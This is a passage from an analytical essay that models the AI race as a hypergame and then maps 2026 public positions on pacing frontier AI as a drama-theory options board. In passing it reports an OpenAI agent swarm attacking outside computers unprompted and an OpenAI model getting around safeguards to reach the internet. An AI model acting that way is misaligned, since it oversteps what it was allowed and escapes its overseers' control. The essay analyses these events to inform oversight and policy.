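| Katzke and Futerman | United States and a rival, mainly China | Develop ASI or refrain | A race endangers even the winner | Stag hunt |
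| Tan | Two competitors already racing | Deploy or wait | Catastrophe hurts leader and follower equally | Race to deploy first |
| Roussel and colleagues | Frontrunner and laggard | Race or pause | The cost of losing control, compared with the prize and the size of the lead | Four possible games |
| Graylin | United States and China | Pursue superintelligence or spread existing AI | A lone pursuer of superintelligence gains little that lasts | Stag hunt |

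### Two estimates of the same risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, but they list differing perceptions as one feature a later model could add. A hypergame can represent those differences. There appears to be no published hypergame about AI competition, so the example below uses invented numbers. Its two actors, A and B, do not stand for particular countries.

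Both actors value joint restraint at 6, a sole lead at 10, a race without loss of control at 5, being left behind at 1 and loss of control at 0. They disagree only about how likely loss of control is. A puts the chance at 10 per cent if one side races and 20 per cent if both do, while B puts it at 50 and 60 per cent respectively. Each multiplies the value of an outcome by the chance that control holds.

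| Outcome for one actor | Value if control holds | Expected value, by A's estimate | Expected value, by B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma and B ranks them as in a stag hunt, but only because they disagree about the risk. If p is the chance of losing control when one side races, racing alone is worth 10(1 − p), which equals the value of joint restraint when p is 40 per cent. An actor who estimates p to be lower than that would most like to race alone, while one who estimates it to be higher prefers joint restraint.

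Suppose each actor assumes the other shares its estimate. A believes both are in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races and expects B to race too. B believes both are in a stag hunt and that both like joint restraint best. This gives B some reason to expect A to hold back, and B will hold back too if it thinks the chance of that is more than 60 per cent. If B holds back, A races alone, and B gets 0.5, its worst outcome, instead of the 6 it expected.

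A is surprised too, though pleasantly, because it expected 4 and gets 9. In A's perceived game, racing is always better, so B's restraint makes no sense to A, which may now wrongly suspect B of running a secret programme. In B's perceived game, A would race only if it expected B to race, so B may try to reassure A that B's intentions are peaceful. This would not stop A from racing, because A would race whatever it believed about B's intentions.

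In Bennett and Dando's arms race, the states feared each other because each was mistaken about what the other wanted. In the AI hypergame, each actor is wrong about the other's estimate of the risk, and at least one is also wrong about the technology. The hypergame shows what follows from the two estimates but not which is better. If B is right about the risk, A gets only 5 from racing, less than from joint restraint. If A is right, B is giving up a possible lead because it overestimates the risk.

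### What better information would change

Once B learns A's estimate, it knows that A will race. Racing is then worth 2 to B, compared with 0.5 for not racing, so both race. B avoids its worst outcome, but A's expected value falls from 9 to 4, and both actors think loss of control is 10 percentage points more likely than when only A raced. Better understanding has made the conflict more dangerous, so a mediator could not assume that telling each side what the other believes would calm it.

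A therefore has reason to hide its estimate. A gains if B overestimates how worried A is, because B may then hold back. If B understands this, it will be sceptical when A says it is worried, even if A has changed its mind.

A would race whether or not B did, so learning B's estimate can change A's choice only if A treats it as evidence about the risk. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior probabilities cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. If A and B still disagree after comparing their estimates openly, they must have started from different assumptions or be reasoning differently. They would then do better to examine those assumptions than to repeat their conclusions.

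Suppose new evidence raises A's estimate of the risk to 45 per cent if one side races and 55 per cent if both do. Racing alone is then worth 5.5 to A, less than joint restraint, so both actors have the stag hunt ranking. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is a race, and A would hold back only if it were more than 77 per cent sure that B would too. If A's estimate for one side racing were just above the 40 per cent threshold, A would have to be almost certain, because joint restraint would be only slightly better than racing alone, while being left behind would be much worse than both racing.

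B also has to know that A has changed its mind. If B thinks A still holds its old estimate, B will race, and if A knows this, it will race too. The result would resemble Bennett and Dando's arms race, even though both wanted joint restraint. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that a shared view of the dangers is not enough, and that the two countries would need ways to establish common knowledge and check each other's commitments.

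If estimates kept rising, each actor would need less trust in the other before holding back. If a second racer always adds 10 percentage points to the risk, then once the risk with one racer passes 87.5 per cent, an actor does better to hold back even if the other races, as in the safest of the four games in Roussel and colleagues. Tan's argument implies that this would never happen, because a follower faces the same risk whatever it does. In the worked example, B adds 10 points to the risk by joining the race, so the catastrophe only nearly cancels out when B compares its options. If loss of control were worth −10 instead of 0, B would still prefer to race against a racing A, at −4 instead of −4.5. B would hold back while A raced only if loss of control were worse than −15.

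The dispute between Tan and the advocates of restraint therefore depends partly on the technical question of how much danger a second racer adds. If two hurried projects make an accident much more likely than one does, a government may have reason to stop even when its rival won't. But it has little reason to stop alone if the first project already creates nearly all the danger.

### How each country sees the race

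*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that the idea of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, and quotes President Trump's statement in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Such statements are evidence that American officials value a lead, but they do not show how likely those officials think a loss of control is.

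According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of three American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have mentioned chances of about 10 to 25 per cent that AI will bring catastrophe. Their companies continue to develop AI. In the worked example, anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 40 per cent would rather race alone than join in restraint, so a person could sincerely hold such an estimate and still race. Many other Americans seem more cautious. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

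The evidence about China mostly concerns its goals. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that an expert from a leading Chinese university said at a meeting in Tokyo that AGI was not driving Communist Party policy. The expert described hundreds of smaller companies competing to build products with immediate uses, especially in robotics. This is one unnamed person's account, and the expert also acknowledged that big Chinese companies were pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

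Other researchers reach a similar but more guarded view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor public evidence about its investments supported the claim that it was racing to AGI. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth may be a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese developers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

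If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, an American government that sees it as a determined rival in a race to AGI has the wrong perceived game. A repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues shows how such a country could prefer the baseline pace even if it had little fear of catastrophe. In each round that AGI fails to arrive, the countries collect the profits of ordinary progress. Suppose that accelerating would gain a country 1.9 more than the baseline if AGI arrived. If the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 50 per cent, the baseline must bring 1.9 more in ordinary profits per round to be worth choosing. If the chance is 5 per cent, an extra 0.1 is enough. A government may therefore keep to the baseline for its ordinary profits while it thinks AGI is far away, and accelerate when AGI seems close.

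If the United States races to beat China in AI, it could cause China to start racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races may persuade its rival that racing is necessary. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race leads each side to interpret even the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao also warns that a government could mistake a faulty AI system for a deliberate attack.

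None of these sources gives a Chinese leader's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by the organisers of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, reports that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This is evidence about what the players thought of China. Neither it nor Kulacki's unnamed expert justifies identifying China with the worried actor B.

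### Why experts disagree about the risk

A and B disagree only modestly compared with real experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects estimates ranging from zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano near 50 per cent. Low estimates tend to come from people who think of AI as a tool its users can control, and high ones from people who expect it to act as an agent with its own aims.

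Field surveyed AI experts to find the reasons for these differences. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he reports that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. If learning about the ideas raises people's estimates of the risk, briefings could change a government's ranking of outcomes. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, and this alone could produce the same pattern. A researcher could separate the two explanations by teaching the ideas to a randomly chosen half of a group and then comparing the two halves' estimates.

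Experts may also give different numbers because they mean different things by "doom". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the term usually includes human extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation, but the exact meaning varies. There is no standard way to calculate the probability of doom, so each estimate depends on the person's own judgement of how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. Since no such event has happened before, nobody can check these estimates against past cases.

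Averages and broad categories can hide differences that matter for the hypergame. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of over 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as permanent loss of control. That group would include both someone who answered 10 per cent and someone who answered 60 per cent, but in the worked example the first would most like to race alone and the second would prefer joint restraint.

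### Where the hypergame fits badly

An analyst cannot observe a government's estimate of the risk directly and may not be able to infer it from the government's behaviour. If A were less sure that winning the race would let it dominate others, it might value a sole lead at 6.5 instead of 10. Even with its low estimate of the risk, it would then expect only 5.85 from racing alone and would prefer joint restraint. An observer who saw A hold back could not tell whether it feared the technology or doubted the value of winning. The two cases call for different arguments, since evidence that the system was safe might start an arms race in the first case but have little effect in the second.

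Treating a country as a single actor also hides disagreements inside it. In Perry World House's volume of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps writes about how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Other experts in the volume disagree over whether the greater danger is the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI. Graylin says that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about the Chinese company DeepSeek's innovations before it became prominent in January 2025. If a government does not know what its own companies can do, its official estimate may have little effect on how fast they work.

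Suppose half of A's officials put the risk from a single racer at 10 per cent and the other half put it at 70 per cent. None of them is indifferent between racing alone and joint restraint, but A would be if it were treated as one player holding their average estimate of 40 per cent. A's policy will depend on which group has more influence. The analyst could draw the two groups as separate players, but would then need to describe how each group, and any groups in B, sees the conflict. If B tried to persuade A as though it were a single player, it might also strengthen the wrong group. For example, if B made threats to show how frightened it was, the officials in A who wanted to race could cite the threats as proof that B was dangerous.

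Besides racing or holding back, a country can attack its rival. Players in the Intelligence Rising exercises often had strong safety programmes, but a country that was behind started a conflict before the leader could finish. In the worked example, B cannot respond when A takes the lead. If B could attack A's data centres and had a one-in-three chance of leaving A with nothing, A's sole lead would be worth 6, no better than joint restraint. A government that overlooked this option could suffer the same kind of strategic surprise as the French in 1940.

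Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal that the powers deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They point out that this works only if everyone already believes the others would carry out the threat. A power that had not heard of the threat, or had heard of it but did not believe it, could start a war by continuing to build.

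Some disagreements would remain even if A and B had identical estimates of every risk. The Intelligence Rising organisers found that countries started conflicts partly to stop a rival from permanently imposing its values on the world. If B rated being left behind at −5 instead of 1, it would need to be 82 per cent sure of A's restraint before holding back, up from 60 per cent. Research into controlling AI would not ease this fear, because a controlled system would still belong to the rival.

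*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) starts from this kind of rivalry. Each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows a country down, any country that pauses while its rival continues will fall behind on the measure it cares about most. The result is a prisoner's dilemma that follows from what the countries want, so it would remain even if they agreed about the risk.

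How bad defeat would be compared with catastrophe also depends on values. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which being completely disempowered by a rival state is as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. Allowing for this preference could make racing more tempting, particularly when the chance of catastrophe is low, because losing the race would be less bad.

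A's decision depends just as much on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. If A valued loss of control at −30 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, equal to A's estimate of the risk. Someone who wanted A to hold back could try to persuade it that an accident was more likely or would be worse. Technical evidence could support the first argument. The second depends partly on what A thinks it owes to people in other countries and future generations, and a hypergame can only record A's view on that.

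## Public positions on AI restraint drawn as a confrontation

Confrontation analysis starts from what the parties say in public, whereas an analyst who models the AI race as a hypergame has to guess what each government privately thinks of the risk. In the last months of 2026, AI companies and governments made many public statements about whether to slow down. No published study appears to have applied drama theory to this dispute, so the options board below is an illustration based on public statements up to early December 2026.

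### What each party has said

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories warned that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI systems were starting to help build their own successors, he wrote, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computers without being asked to. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety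 standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow development, and that the steps that would slow it all depend on somebody else.

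Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

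Governments were less welcoming. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that within three days of the essay President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance.

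On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a significant positive step".

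The two leading companies made further statements on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. The company delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised not to use any new leading model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

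### The options board

Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals overlap, though the two companies describe them differently. OpenAI thinks a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Amodei would let regulators block the training or release of a model that crosses such a threshold without adequate safeguards. In the table, "waits at thresholds" covers both proposals, and "open" means a party has taken no clear position.

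| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's position | Meta's position | US government's position | China's position | Threatened future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI wait at thresholds | Yes | Yes | Open | No | Open | No (inferred) |
| Meta waits at thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No | Open | No |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
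| US government makes safety rules binding | Yes | Yes | Open | No | Open | No |
| US government joins international limits on pace | Yes | Open | Open | No (inferred) | Open | No |
| China joins international limits on pace | Yes | Open | Open | Open | No (inferred) | No |
| Anthropic or OpenAI stops training alone | No | No | Open | No | Open | Yes, if it decides that going on is too dangerous, but others doubt it (inferred) |

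Three rows each combine an option of Anthropic's with the same option of OpenAI's, so the board has ten options in all.

Some entries are less well supported than they look. OpenAI's "Yes" to binding rules comes from a call for mandatory national regulation that Reuters reported in September, and the company's November statement doesn't mention legislation. China's "No" comes from a newspaper's attack on one version of an international arrangement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and Beijing might accept limits without those restrictions.

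The American "No" to international limits is also inferred from Trump's refusal to slow down. His government and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote, but exchanging warnings doesn't limit anyone's pace. They have also agreed to hold talks, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Parties in a confrontation need to know what the others mean, so an analyst would have to check whether the two names cover the same subjects. They may well, because Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump ordered the US government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and the American name may only reflect that order.

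The last row comes from two conditional promises. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A government that wants American companies to move fast would lose something if either company acted on its promise, though neither presents it as a threat.

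The dilemmas below follow Bryant's later version of drama theory, which needs only positions, intentions and doubts.

| Party | Dilemma | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trust: Anthropic may not wait at thresholds | OpenAI's stated doubt about other companies in general |
| Anthropic | Trust: OpenAI may not wait at thresholds | Inferred from Anthropic's emphasis on verification |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Persuasion: the US government and Meta will act against their position | Public refusals |
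| Anthropic | Persuasion: China will act against its position | Inferred |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Rejection: others doubt that either would stop alone | Inferred from their conduct |
| Meta, US government, China | None | The expected course of events suits their declared positions |

The parties that want change have all the dilemmas. Meta and the two governments are as comfortable as Iran was on Bryant's first board.

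### Companies that agree but cannot check each other

OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an incident. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an OpenAI model had got around safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that expects its rival to use such a pause to get ahead has a trust dilemma even if the rival has publicly promised to be careful.

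Embedded evaluators deal with part of this. They can examine how a company trains a model as well as the finished product, and talk to its staff. Infobae reports that Anthropic would let them publish without editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding simply for being unfavourable. If OpenAI's evaluators had the same freedom, each company could read an outsider's account of whether the other was keeping its promises.

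The evaluators would still need to know what counts as crossing a threshold. The White House accord does little to settle this, since it leaves each company to work with its own auditor and, as Business Standard notes, specifies no single method of testing. If Anthropic's evaluators used one test for danger and OpenAI's used another, both companies could pass while one moved much faster.

OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI considers changes in its own scores over time commercially sensitive but has published them, which is a useful concession because rivals can examine them. But companies' scores are comparable only if they test their models on the same text and calculate the results in the same way. Later training or better tools may also make a model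 much better at carrying out tasks without improving how well it predicts ordinary text. A company could then stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous system.

American competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing on shared thresholds that limit how fast they improve their products, so Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. Detecting a breach might not deter it, because a company might accept a bad report from its evaluators if going first were valuable enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. The best remedies for the trust dilemma therefore need government help, which the government has so far refused to give.

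### A government under no pressure

A party can deal with a persuasion dilemma by making its proposal more attractive. Amodei tells Washington that the United States would keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown, partly because chip controls would hold China back. According to Alberto, Altman has hinted that an agreement could win Trump a Nobel Peace Prize.

The promise of a continued American lead gives Chinese officials, who can read it too, less reason to join the plan. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. It draws on the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a country that is behind stops racing once it sees catastrophe as bad enough, but not because its supply of chips is reduced. If the model is right, Anthropic might do better with China by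 offering evidence about accidents. The same evidence might persuade Trump, who says that the danger is a hoax.

The other way is to make refusal less attractive. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, after midterm elections in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI, and that Democratic leaders want a bill. Trump could veto one, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. But he would have to defend the veto, which he avoids as long as no bill reaches him.

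Congress may also change how the White House sees Anthropic's proposal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence. Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor could seem moderate next to a ban. Trump might equally treat the bill as proof that any regulation would lead to stricter regulation. An analyst preparing for January should write down both possibilities and watch which arguments the White House starts to use.

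A law would force Meta to comply whatever Zuckerberg thought. Until there is one, Anthropic can only make holding out less attractive. Amodei describes a method that he says has worked before: when people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. This could plausibly get Meta to admit evaluators, but it seems less likely to make Meta give up months of progress. Amodei adds that a company has the most influence of this kind when it leads the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing to superintelligence encourages competitors to race too, and that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example without leading.

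If the United States and China both accepted limits, they would face trust dilemmas that neither has now. Amodei compares his speed limit to the arms treaties from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see whether its computers are training a new model or answering questions about recipes. It notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which the parties could not detect from a distance. By that reasoning, the two governments should begin with conduct that leaves visible evidence. Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Even the lowest level would need some form of inspection, because a laboratory can work on a pathogen as privately as a data centre can train a model.

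### Promises to stop alone

There are good reasons to doubt that either company would stop while the others continued. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei now calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") says that both companies kept releasing their most advanced models after September and told critics they meant to moderate the pace of this work, not to stop it.

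Their recent delays are some evidence for the other side. OpenAI stopped some of its work in September, but only after one of its models had escaped its controls. Anthropic's six-week delay is more interesting because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which will make up some of the lost time but not all of it. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

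A delay is convincing evidence of a company's intentions only if it harms the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Many things move a share price, and the company had been listed for less than two weeks. But an observer who already doubted Anthropic could reasonably conclude that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company.

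January will be a better test. Amodei says that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by then. Anthropic could publish the goals it has to meet and let its embedded evaluators announce whether it has met them. If it had not, and Anthropic kept waiting while OpenAI trained a new model, its promise to stop for safety's sake would be much easier to believe. If it started on time with the goals unmet, the doubters would have been right. At present, Anthropic both sets the goals and judges the results, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it started because its security work succeeded or because it decided not to wait any longer.

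The larger promise, to stop altogether, would require each company to say in advance what evidence would convince it that continuing was too dangerous. At present the condition is only a belief held by its executives, so nobody else can know when it has been met. A company could give evaluators the power to trigger a stop, or write the condition into a contract that entitles a customer to damages for breach. Either commitment would be persuasive because directors would be reluctant to agree to it.

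Even a believable promise from Anthropic to stop might put little pressure on the US government, which might rely on OpenAI, Google or xAI instead. In Howard's original version of the theory, Anthropic would then face a deterrence dilemma, which a firmer promise would not remove. Anthropic and OpenAI could change this if they trusted each other enough to both promise to stop under the same conditions. The government would then stand to lose two of its leading developers at once.

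### Role-play as a check on the board

The board contains only options that somebody has mentioned in public. People playing the parties can think of others, and role-play exercises about AI have produced a good deal of experience with this. A 2024 account by the organisers of Intelligence Rising draws on 43 games over four years, in which teams played governments and companies developing AI. International agreements recurred in the games, and so did challenges to whether they would hold. This fits the board, where an agreement between the United States and China would replace persuasion dilemmas with trust dilemmas.

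The board has its own weakness, but it is easier to check than the organisers' evidence. Anyone can compare its entries with speeches and essays and dispute them, while readers of a role-play account have to rely on what the organisers noticed and on players who may share the organisers' view of AI. A team playing Anthropic also has no shareholders, and nobody loses money if it stops training.

Each could make up for some of what the other lacks. Organisers could give players the board as part of their briefing, let them negotiate, and record every option they used that was not on it. Some Intelligence Rising players, for example, chose to attack a leading rival. The board omits that option because no party to the present dispute has publicly threatened it, but the US government and China would both have to consider it before accepting limits.

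### Taking the board into a meeting

A consultant who drew this board for one of the companies would have to decide how far to believe the public statements. UA.News points out that Amodei's November essay was his first major piece since Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the subject as largely commercial. A company that is ahead may gain from rules that slow everyone else, and Trump may sincerely believe that fear of AI is a hoax or may find it useful to say so. Drama theory can begin with insincere positions, because a public commitment affects what others expect, but an analyst who recommends a remedy has to consider the real motives. If Trump is worried about the risk but does not want to look weak, better evidence of danger will achieve less than a proposal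 he could present as his own.

All five parties are divided internally. Over a thousand employees have asked for tools to slow down work their own companies are doing. The president and the incoming Congress disagree about regulation, and some of the members who want it would go much further than Amodei. The Global Times is a state newspaper, but its article does not show what Chinese officials would accept in private talks. Giving Congress its own column as a separate party would be worthwhile from January, when it will be able to send the president a bill he doesn't want.

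Private sessions would fill some of these gaps but create a risk of leaks. To find its dilemmas, Anthropic would have to tell the analyst how long it could really wait and what would make it give up. A rival that learned this would know how long to hold out. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, a leak could also affect its share price. Governments would be even more careful about revealing which concessions on chips they might make.

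Howard's alternative was open mediation, in which everyone works from the same table. It suits the trust dilemmas between Anthropic and OpenAI, but without an exemption from competition law, their executives might not be able to meet to discuss how fast each will train its models. A mediator who met them separately and passed one company's plans to the other could create the same legal problem. The first meeting could instead cover how evaluators should measure capability and report incidents, and leave out the dates and sizes of training runs. The accord already commits its signatories to meet regularly about safety standards.

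The analyst would also have to keep updating the board. A mid-September version would have included neither the White House accord nor Anthropic's delay. By the end of January, Democrats will control Congress and Anthropic will have started training its next model or extended its delay. Each entry needs a date and a source so that a negotiator can tell whether a party still holds the position or last mentioned it three months ago.
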